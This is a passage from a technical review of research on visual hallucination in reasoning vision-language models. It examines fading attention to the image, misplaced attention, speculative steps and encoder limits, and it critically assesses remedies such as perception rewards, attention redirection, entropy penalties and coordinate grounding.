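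The photographs with a removed part provide a more direct check, because Luo and colleagues asked nine models the same question about each one in two independent runs. Their counts imply that 78% to 97% of a model's wrong answers, depending on the model, were wrong again in the second run. For GPT-6.1 Sol, this was 232 of 240. In six of the nine models, correct answers were slightly less likely to recur than wrong ones, so agreement between the two runs would not have identified the errors. Two runs are a weaker test of consistency than ten, and counting "clearly visible" and "hard to see" as the same wrong answer makes the errors look somewhat more stable than they were. All nine models missed the same 73 parts, which suggests that asking several different models would not solve the problem either.

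Reasoning may also make errors more uniform. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) had two text-only Qwen3 models answer each problem eight times, with thinking mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, thinking raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem were identical, typically by 13 percentage points. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, it rose from 65% to 77% for the eight-billion-parameter model. The result held when Althoubi counted only problems on which both modes made errors. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) points out, also for text-only models, that extra samples only strengthen the wrong majority if the most likely answer is wrong.

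These results are compatible with the gains that Welch and colleagues found. When Althoubi's models used thinking, most samples were wrong on fewer than half as many problems. High agreement among samples can therefore be a better sign of a correct answer overall, even though the remaining errors are harder to catch.

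## Why the written steps leave the image behind, and what has been tried

When a model's chains all end in the same wrong answer, sampling more of them does not help. Researchers have therefore looked for the cause inside the chain and tried to change it. Some blame how much attention the model gives the image, or which part of the image it attends to. Others blame speculative sentences, or the design of VLMs, which encode the image before any reasoning begins. A change that works supports the explanation behind it, but often only weakly, because most changes alter several things at once.

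### A juice stall without cups

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. Every reasoning model did worse overall than its base model on five benchmarks of perception and hallucination.

Two models were asked whether a photograph of a stall selling orange juice showed a cup. The original model correctly answered no. The reasoning model listed the oranges, the signs and a table, and noted that the image did not show any cups directly, but answered yes because "the context strongly suggests their presence". R1-Onevision made the same mistake with a baseball game in which no ball was visible, reasoning that such games "inherently involve a ball".

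The juice-stall error closely resembles the oven example. The chain of thought described the picture correctly, including the absence of a cup, but the common-sense prior then overrode that observation. A better view of the stall might therefore not have helped.

To explain such errors, Liu and colleagues measured attention. Each time a model writes a token, it divides a fixed total of attention among all the earlier tokens, and each token's share determines how much the model draws on it. R1-Onevision gave less attention to the image and more to the question than Qwen2.5-VL-7B did. When the researchers made R1-Onevision's reasoning chains longer, the image's share fell further.

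Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern in what models write. They cut each chain into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark two kinds of doubt. Doubts about the reasoning, such as "Wait, my earlier assumption might be wrong", became more common until about the middle of the chain and then rarer. Doubts about the picture, such as "Maybe I misinterpreted the object in the picture", declined from beginning to end. Attention in Kimi-VL and three other models also moved from the image to their own text.

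The image's share of attention falls partly because the reasoning adds more text to the input. If a model spread its attention evenly over 1,000 visual tokens and 100 text tokens, the image would get 91% at first and 74% after 250 tokens of reasoning. The measured fall can be much steeper. In an example from *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025), the image's share dropped to almost nothing over about 250 tokens.

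A model can retain visual information even when a low share of its attention goes to the image. Once it has written that a tennis player's shorts are black, it can take the colour from that sentence. Jin and colleagues also measured attention on mathematics and logic problems, where it makes sense to read the diagram first and calculate afterwards. The fall in attention is harmful only if the early description was wrong or left something out.

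### Longer and shorter chains

If fading attention causes errors, changing the length of the chain should change accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested this on five reasoning models and six benchmarks by capping the number of tokens, adding the word "Wait" to extend chains, and steering the models with the average difference between the hidden states of long and short chains.

Accuracy generally rose with the length of the reasoning and then fell, and the best length was greater for mathematics than for questions about hallucination. Leaving the reasoning empty also lowered accuracy, even on the perception questions, so less reasoning was not always better for those either. However, these models had been trained to reason before answering, and empty chains would have been rare in their training, which may explain some of the drop.

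The steering may have changed more than chain length. Models tend to write more on hard questions, so the difference between long and short chains may also reflect how hard the questions were.

Liu and colleagues then proposed a single score, RH-AUC, for how well a model keeps both abilities as its chains change length. At each length, they measure accuracy on reasoning questions (R) and on perception questions (H), and rescale both to run from 0 to 1. They sort the pairs by R, plot H against R, and take the area under the line:

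RH-AUC = sum over neighbouring points of ½ × (Rᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ) × (Hᵢ₊₁ + Hᵢ)

Suppose a model's rescaled reasoning scores at three lengths are 0, 0.5 and 1. If its perception scores are 1, 0.8 and 0, it keeps most of its perception at the middle length, and the area is 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65. If they are 1, 0.2 and 0, it has already lost most of its perception by the middle length, and the area is 0.35.

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of four of the nine models tested on 500 reasoning and 500 perception questions, with each model at its normal length.

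| Model | Perception | Reasoning | RH-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision-7B | 55.7 | 44.2 | 0.46 |
| ThinkLite-VL-7B | 63.3 | 50.4 | 0.52 |
| MM-R1-7B | 60.3 | 54.0 | 0.57 |
| Ocean-R1-7B | 62.3 | 51.8 | 0.63 |

Ocean-R1-7B scored highest of the nine models and wrote the shortest chains, about 90 tokens per perception question. Models trained first to imitate written chains and then with reinforcement learning scored lower on average than models trained with reinforcement learning alone.

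RH-AUC is hard to interpret by itself. A model whose perception improves steadily along with its reasoning (0, 0.5, 1 on both) scores 0.5, the same as a model that gains one and loses the other in equal steps. If the rescaling uses each model's own best and worst scores, RH-AUC does not reflect the model's overall accuracy. ThinkLite-VL scores close to Ocean-R1 on both kinds of question but far below it on RH-AUC. All nine models come from Qwen2.5-VL, and Liu and colleagues compared training methods that other teams had chosen, so the results cannot show why one model did better than another.

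### Stopping early and looking again

Tian and colleagues interrupted the chains of three seven-billion-parameter reasoning models at commas, full stops and line breaks and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy rose early in the chain and then levelled off. On MMStar and HallusionBench, where answers depend more on the image, it fell by over two points from its peak, which cancelled most of the gain.

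GPT-5 then classified the errors of one of the models, Vision-R1, by cause. It attributed 55% to perception and 33% to logic. The remaining 12% were errors of knowledge, which included violations of common sense, or fit no category. Expectations may still often mislead the model, because GPT-5's instructions counted visual hallucinations, which expectations can cause, as perception errors.

Tian and colleagues estimated that stopping the reasoning earlier would have corrected most of the perception errors. But they counted an error as recoverable if the answer was right at any of the stopping points, which they call a loose measure. It has the same weakness as counting a question as solved when one of eight sampled answers is right.

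Using early stopping in practice means choosing when to stop without knowing the answer. A fixed limit would work poorly because the best length differs between tasks. Jin and colleagues recommend deciding by the type of task, but that rule cannot identify the individual questions on which the steps do harm.

Tian and colleagues also tried to make the model attend to the image again while it reasoned. At four points in the chain, they either showed the image again at a lower resolution or inserted a phrase such as "I have to look back". Attention to the image jumped each time. The table gives the average accuracy over four benchmarks, in per cent. The first column was calculated from the separate benchmark scores.

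| Model | Ordinary chain | Inserted phrases | Image shown again |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 49.1 | 49.7 | 50.6 |
| Vision-R1-7B | 50.4 | 51.0 | 51.7 |

The gains are too small to support their conclusion that forgetting the image is the fundamental cause of the trouble. In the error analysis, Vision-R1 got roughly 47% of the questions wrong, and 55% of those errors came from perception, which is about 26% of all the questions. A gain of 1.5 points would fix about 6% of the perception errors.

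The small gain may have other explanations. The repeated image had less detail than the original, and repeating an image cannot recover what the encoder missed the first time. The models may also have used the repeated image and reached the same conclusion. Lyu and colleagues also had mixed results when they inserted an instruction to check the image.

### Rewarding correct perception in mid-chain

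Tian and colleagues got a larger gain from training. Their method, which they call VAPO, tests during reinforcement learning whether the model can still answer questions about the picture:

1. GPT-5 sees each training image without its question and writes 20 short claims about it, half of them false. For a photograph of a bus on a trailer, one true claim was that the rear of the bus displays the number 1853, and one false claim was that many of its windows are shattered.
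2. The model writes its chain for the question as usual.
3. The training program cuts the chain at 20 random points. At each one, it adds a claim and has the model judge it, yes or no.
4. The model earns a reward for correct judgements, in addition to the usual rewards for the right answer and the right format.

The perception reward is a weighted average of the judgements:

R_perc = Σ wₖsₖ ÷ Σ wₖ, with wₖ = exp(1.5 × aₖ ÷ T)

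Here sₖ is 1 if the model judged claim k correctly and 0 if not, aₖ is the position of the cut, and T is the length of the chain. A claim at the end counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the start, because perception seemed to weaken along the chain. The program multiplies R_perc by 0.1 and adds it only when the final answer is right. Without that condition, the model could earn the reward by writing almost nothing.

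Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 51.6% on six benchmarks after ordinary reinforcement learning and 56.0% after training on the same data with the perception reward, which added about half an hour to the 19 hours of training. The model trained with the reward beat Vision-R1, which had about five times as much training data, by 2.0 points on mathematical benchmarks and 3.2 on general ones. The reward also helped the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored 64.9% without it and 68.8% with it.

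Two control experiments help explain the gain. In the first, Tian and colleagues turned the claims into ordinary extra training questions. On a smaller training set, this raised the average only from 49.0% to 49.3%, while using the same claims as a reward raised it to 51.0%, so the gain did not come just from extra training on simple visual facts.

In the second experiment, researchers rewarded the model directly for giving the image more attention. The average was 51.8%, practically the same as with ordinary training. This is the best evidence that the amount of attention is a symptom and not the main cause, because raising it should otherwise have improved the answers.

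The claims also provide a direct test of whether perception fades. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged claims less accurately the later the chain was cut, ending near the 50% expected from guessing. After training, its accuracy stayed at around 90% throughout. Part of the original model's decline may reflect confusion about the task, since a claim about a bus window is unexpected in the middle of a calculation, whereas the trained model had practised this exact test.

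It is unclear how much the reward helps with images that defy expectations. Accuracy on HallusionBench, which includes optical illusions, was 57.4%, compared with 53.2% after ordinary training. But the claims concern details of ordinary pictures, and Tian and colleagues did not test the model on kitchens without ovens or kettles without spouts.

### Attention to the wrong part of the image

A model might give the image plenty of attention but look in the wrong place. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim*, tested this on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs that marks the region containing each answer. Their measure is

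relevant-region ratio = (average attention per visual token in the marked region) ÷ (average attention per visual token in the whole image)

A ratio of 1 means the model gives the region no preference. They compared a direct prompt, a prompt to reason, and a prompt to find the relevant region. On about 1,450 questions, the reasoning prompt gave the lowest ratio and lower accuracy than the direct prompt. The region prompt gave the highest ratio and also improved accuracy.

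Peng and colleagues describe this as attention that drifts during reasoning, but they measured it at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. The measurement therefore shows that an instruction to reason changes how the model initially reads the picture, but it can't show what happens later in the chain. Correct answers also had higher ratios than wrong ones, possibly because the model finds the right region more readily on easier questions.

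In most of the failures examined, the chain described the picture largely correctly but still ended in the wrong answer. For example, a chain might describe the whole scene in detail but leave out the sign that the question was about. This seems to conflict with the finding that 55% of Vision-R1's errors come from perception, but the questions differ, and so do the definitions of a perception error. A model that describes everything except the relevant sign has said nothing false about the image, but it has also not perceived what it needed to.

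Their remedy needs no training. Each layer of a model contains several attention heads, each of which spreads its own attention over the earlier tokens. Peng and colleagues find the heads that attend strongly to the image and focus on a small area of it, use them to guess the relevant region, and increase their attention to that region while the model answers.

The method does find heads that matter for accuracy. Blocking the chosen heads in Qwen2.5-VL-3B from attending to the image lowered accuracy on TextVQA from 87.6% to 24.3%, while blocking randomly chosen heads lowered it only to 83.4%.

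Redirecting the attention improved accuracy much less than blocking it reduced accuracy. Over four models and three benchmarks, accuracy rose in 10 of the 12 comparisons, with a median change of about 0.9 points. The largest gain was for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on HaloQuest, a set of questions meant to provoke hallucinations, from 66.7% to 74.0%. The two declines were for the strongest model, Qwen3-VL-30B, on HaloQuest (69.2% to 68.1%) and for Qwen2-VL-7B on MMStar (1.3 points). Attention to the right place seems necessary for a correct answer but is often not enough.

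### Speculative steps

The chain about the juice stall went wrong at the sentence that moved from what the picture showed to what such stalls usually have. Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, call such steps "divergent thinking". They had GPT-5 label the steps in R1-Onevision's chains as divergent or ordinary, and three graduate annotators checked the labels. The divergent steps contained hallucinations about five times as often as the ordinary ones.

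This fits the idea that errors enter the chain through common-sense associations, but the labels may make the link look stronger than it is. A sentence about something missing from the picture looks speculative because the thing isn't there, so the annotators may have been sorting the steps partly by whether they were false.

Ma and colleagues also found that chains with many invented objects were followed by answers with many invented objects, with a correlation above 0.96. They take this as a sign that errors spread from the chain to the answer. But the correlation would also appear if some pictures were hard to describe, because both the chain and the answer would then contain more errors. The planted-sentence experiments are better evidence that errors spread, because the researchers changed the chain themselves.

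To detect speculative steps automatically, they use a score called visual entropy. The model's last layer converts the hidden state of any token into probabilities for the next word, and the same conversion works for the visual tokens. This gives, for each image patch i, a probability pᵢ that the patch would lead to a particular word. For m patches, the score is

E = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) ÷ log m

For a given total probability, E is low when one or two patches account for most of it, as should happen for the word "cup" when the picture contains a cup, and high when the probability is spread over many patches. As written, the formula also gives a low score to a word that no patch supports, so a low E does not prove that the image supports the word.

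Whenever the score of the next word exceeds 0.5, the method multiplies the probability of every candidate word by e^(−0.75E), where E is that candidate's score. A word with a score of 0.8 loses 45% of its probability, and one with a score of 0.1 loses 7%. The table shows the results when Ma and colleagues applied the penalty to different parts of the chains of one model, PixelReasoner-7B. The first results column gives the sentence-level rate of invented objects in image descriptions, and the second gives accuracy on MathVista, both in per cent.

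| Steps with the penalty | Invented objects | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 62.6 |
| All steps | 16.1 | 61.4 |
| Ordinary steps only | 21.8 | 62.7 |
| Speculative steps only | 15.4 | 64.0 |

Intervening on the speculative steps gave almost all of the benefit, and intervening on the ordinary steps gave almost none. The method partly guarantees this result, so it is weaker support for the explanation than it looks. The penalty depends on a step's score, and ordinary steps are the ones with low scores, so the penalty hardly changes them. A fairer test would change both kinds of step by the same amount.

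The practical result is still useful. The rate of invented objects fell by about a third in all three models tested, and accuracy rose slightly on mathematics, spatial questions and MMStar. On the hardest version of POPE, which asks about absent objects that often appear alongside the ones in the photograph, R1-Onevision improved from 78.5% to 81.6%.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

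Fading attention, misplaced attention and speculation could all produce the same wrong answer, and most of the remedies would help with more than one of them. Lyu and colleagues found that models often attend to the right object and still accept a false claim about it, which counts against both attention explanations. The failure of the attention reward also counts against them, and the text-only training by Ling and colleagues suggests that part of the problem lies in how models weigh evidence. However, the model gets worse at judging claims late in the chain, which supports some real loss of perception.

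An experiment could separately vary the two main candidate causes, the length of the chain and the presence of a common-sense assumption in it. Researchers could take photographs of kitchens without ovens and write the beginning of each chain themselves, making some short and others long. Within each length, half of the beginnings would correctly describe visible things, and the other half would include the remark that kitchens usually have ovens. The model would then continue the chain and answer whether there is an oven.

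If fading attention is the main cause, the long beginnings should do harm even when every sentence in them is correct. If speculation is the main cause, a short beginning that contains the remark should be enough to do harm. Repeating the test with attention redirected to where an oven would stand would show whether the model had attended to that spot and still reached the wrong conclusion, or had not attended to it. None of the studies here tested this combination.

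### Reasoning after the image has been encoded

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning After Perception Means Reasoning Without Vision*, blame the order of operations in nearly all current VLMs. The encoder turns the picture into tokens once, before any reasoning has determined which details are needed. Developers usually train the encoder to match pictures with text, so it tends to lose details that are hard to put into words, such as whether two lines touch. All later reasoning takes place in text. If two pictures with different correct answers end up as the same tokens, no chain of thought can give the right answer to both.

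The Turing Eye Test has 490 images that people can read but that are hard to describe. Models must find text hidden in a detailed scene, read distorted 3D characters, read figures made of coloured dots, as in tests for colour blindness, and recognise fused Chinese characters. Fifteen models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 0 and 2.5% on every task. Giving three of them worked examples hardly helped.

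Gao and colleagues then retrained different parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three of the tasks. Retraining only the vision encoder raised accuracy from zero to between 87% and 94%, while retraining only the language part left it below 1%. The improvement did not carry over to images in a different style, so the encoder had probably learned these particular tasks rather than a general skill.

The results support the claim that text cannot make up for missing visual information. They fit less well with the argument that converting visual features into text-like tokens destroys that information, because retraining the encoder alone left the conversion unchanged and the information still got through.

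Gao and colleagues also claim less than their title suggests. They accept that reasoning in text works for captions and for many questions about what a picture contains, and limit their claim to fine spatial detail. An oven or a cup is easy to name, so by their own account the tokens should preserve it. Their explanation therefore cannot account for the juice stall, though it may apply to a chair whose legs do not quite touch the floor.

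They recommend models that can return to the original image and use their reasoning to decide what to extract from it. Tools for cropping and zooming do some of this, although Gao and colleagues object that the reasoning still happens in text. Giving a model such tools also doesn't ensure that it will use them. When Jin and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 to use tools while it reasoned, it tended to choose text-based ones, such as calculators, over tools that would have helped it see.

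### Marks on the picture

A simpler approach is to add something to the picture that the steps can refer to. Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2025), in *Forgotten Polygons*, asked models how many sides a shape has. Given only text, the models could say that a heptagon has seven sides, but when shown one they tended to answer six or eight, the side counts of more familiar shapes.

The researchers labelled the sides with letters or numbers and told the models to go through the labels before answering. The table gives GPT-4o's percentage accuracy on a heptagon and on an unfamiliar shape, an arrow on top of a plus sign. The first row gives its accuracy with ordinary steps and no labels.

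| Labels | Heptagon, direct | Heptagon, with steps | Arrow on plus, direct | Arrow on plus, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 41 | 0 | 1 |
| Numbers in order | 43 | 100 | 88 | 99 |
| Random letters | 7 | 93 | 3 | 96 |

The rise from 7% to 93% with random letters is more informative than the result with ordered numbers, because the highest number can give away the number of sides. But that rise overstates the effect of the labels, because the 7% came from a direct question and the 93% from a prompt with steps. Compared with ordinary steps on an unmarked heptagon, the gain is from 41% to 93%. Neither the letters nor the steps worked well alone, and the letters without the steps scored lower than no labels at all.

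The result held only partly for other models. With random letters on the heptagon, the steps brought four other models to between 74% and 89%. On the arrow and plus sign, GPT-4-Turbo reached 25% and the three open models no more than 2%. All of these models are now old.

The marks probably help because the model can read and count letters instead of judging shape. But the person who drew the labels had already found every side, which was the hardest part of the task. Labels on an animal's legs might help a model notice the fifth one, but an oven that isn't in the image can't be labeled.

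On MathVerse, whose diagrams are often labeled, Rudman and colleagues told the models to identify the shapes, letters and numbers first. Five models averaged 39.5% with direct answers, 41.5% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and 45.3% with the new instructions. The gain of about four points over ordinary prompting is a more realistic estimate of what the method offers when nobody has prepared the picture for the question.

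### Steps that cite coordinates

A model can also mark objects itself by writing the position of each one it mentions. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* trained Gemma3-4B to do this. When asked which blue object is closest to a brown chair, the trained model named a blue mug and the chair, gave the corners of a box around each, and chose the option "cup".

The training data came from existing questions about counting and spatial relations. Larger models wrote reasoning chains for these questions, and the team kept the chains that reached the right answer. A separate image-segmentation model, SAM3, then outlined every object each chain relied on. The coordinates came from these outlines, so the models that wrote the chains could not generate false ones. The resulting dataset has 19,909 chains with about 107,600 coordinate references, which are boxes in one version and single points in another.

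The team first trained Gemma3-4B to imitate these chains, then used reinforcement learning with one reward for the right answer and another for accurate positions. For boxes, the position reward is the area shared by the model's box and the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover. For points, it depends on how many of the correct objects contain one of the model's points and how many points miss.

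The comparison is well controlled because a third version was trained on the same chains without the coordinates. The versions with coordinates did better than both this version and the original model on two counting benchmarks and four spatial ones. On the spatial questions, they matched and sometimes beat Gemma3-27B, a model nearly seven times the size. Points worked better for counting, and the position reward helped most with boxes on spatial questions. Three of the four spatial benchmarks come from the same sources as the training questions, though with separate test items, so it is less certain how far the gains extend to other kinds of pictures.

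For false inferences, the design of the reward matters more than the average gain. The reward compares the model's objects with a list of objects known to be in the image. It does not penalise extra objects, because the list may be incomplete and the extra objects may be useful. A model that draws a box around an imaginary cup is therefore penalised only if its final answer is wrong or it exceeds a cap on the total number of references.

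Coordinates also do not prove that the model used the image. ViGoRL, for example, gave coordinates for a cave in a blank image. Coordinates do make a claim easy to check, because a person or another program can look at that part of the image. To catch claims about absent objects, the check would have to test whether the cited region contains the named object, and training with a reward for this would require questions about absent objects.
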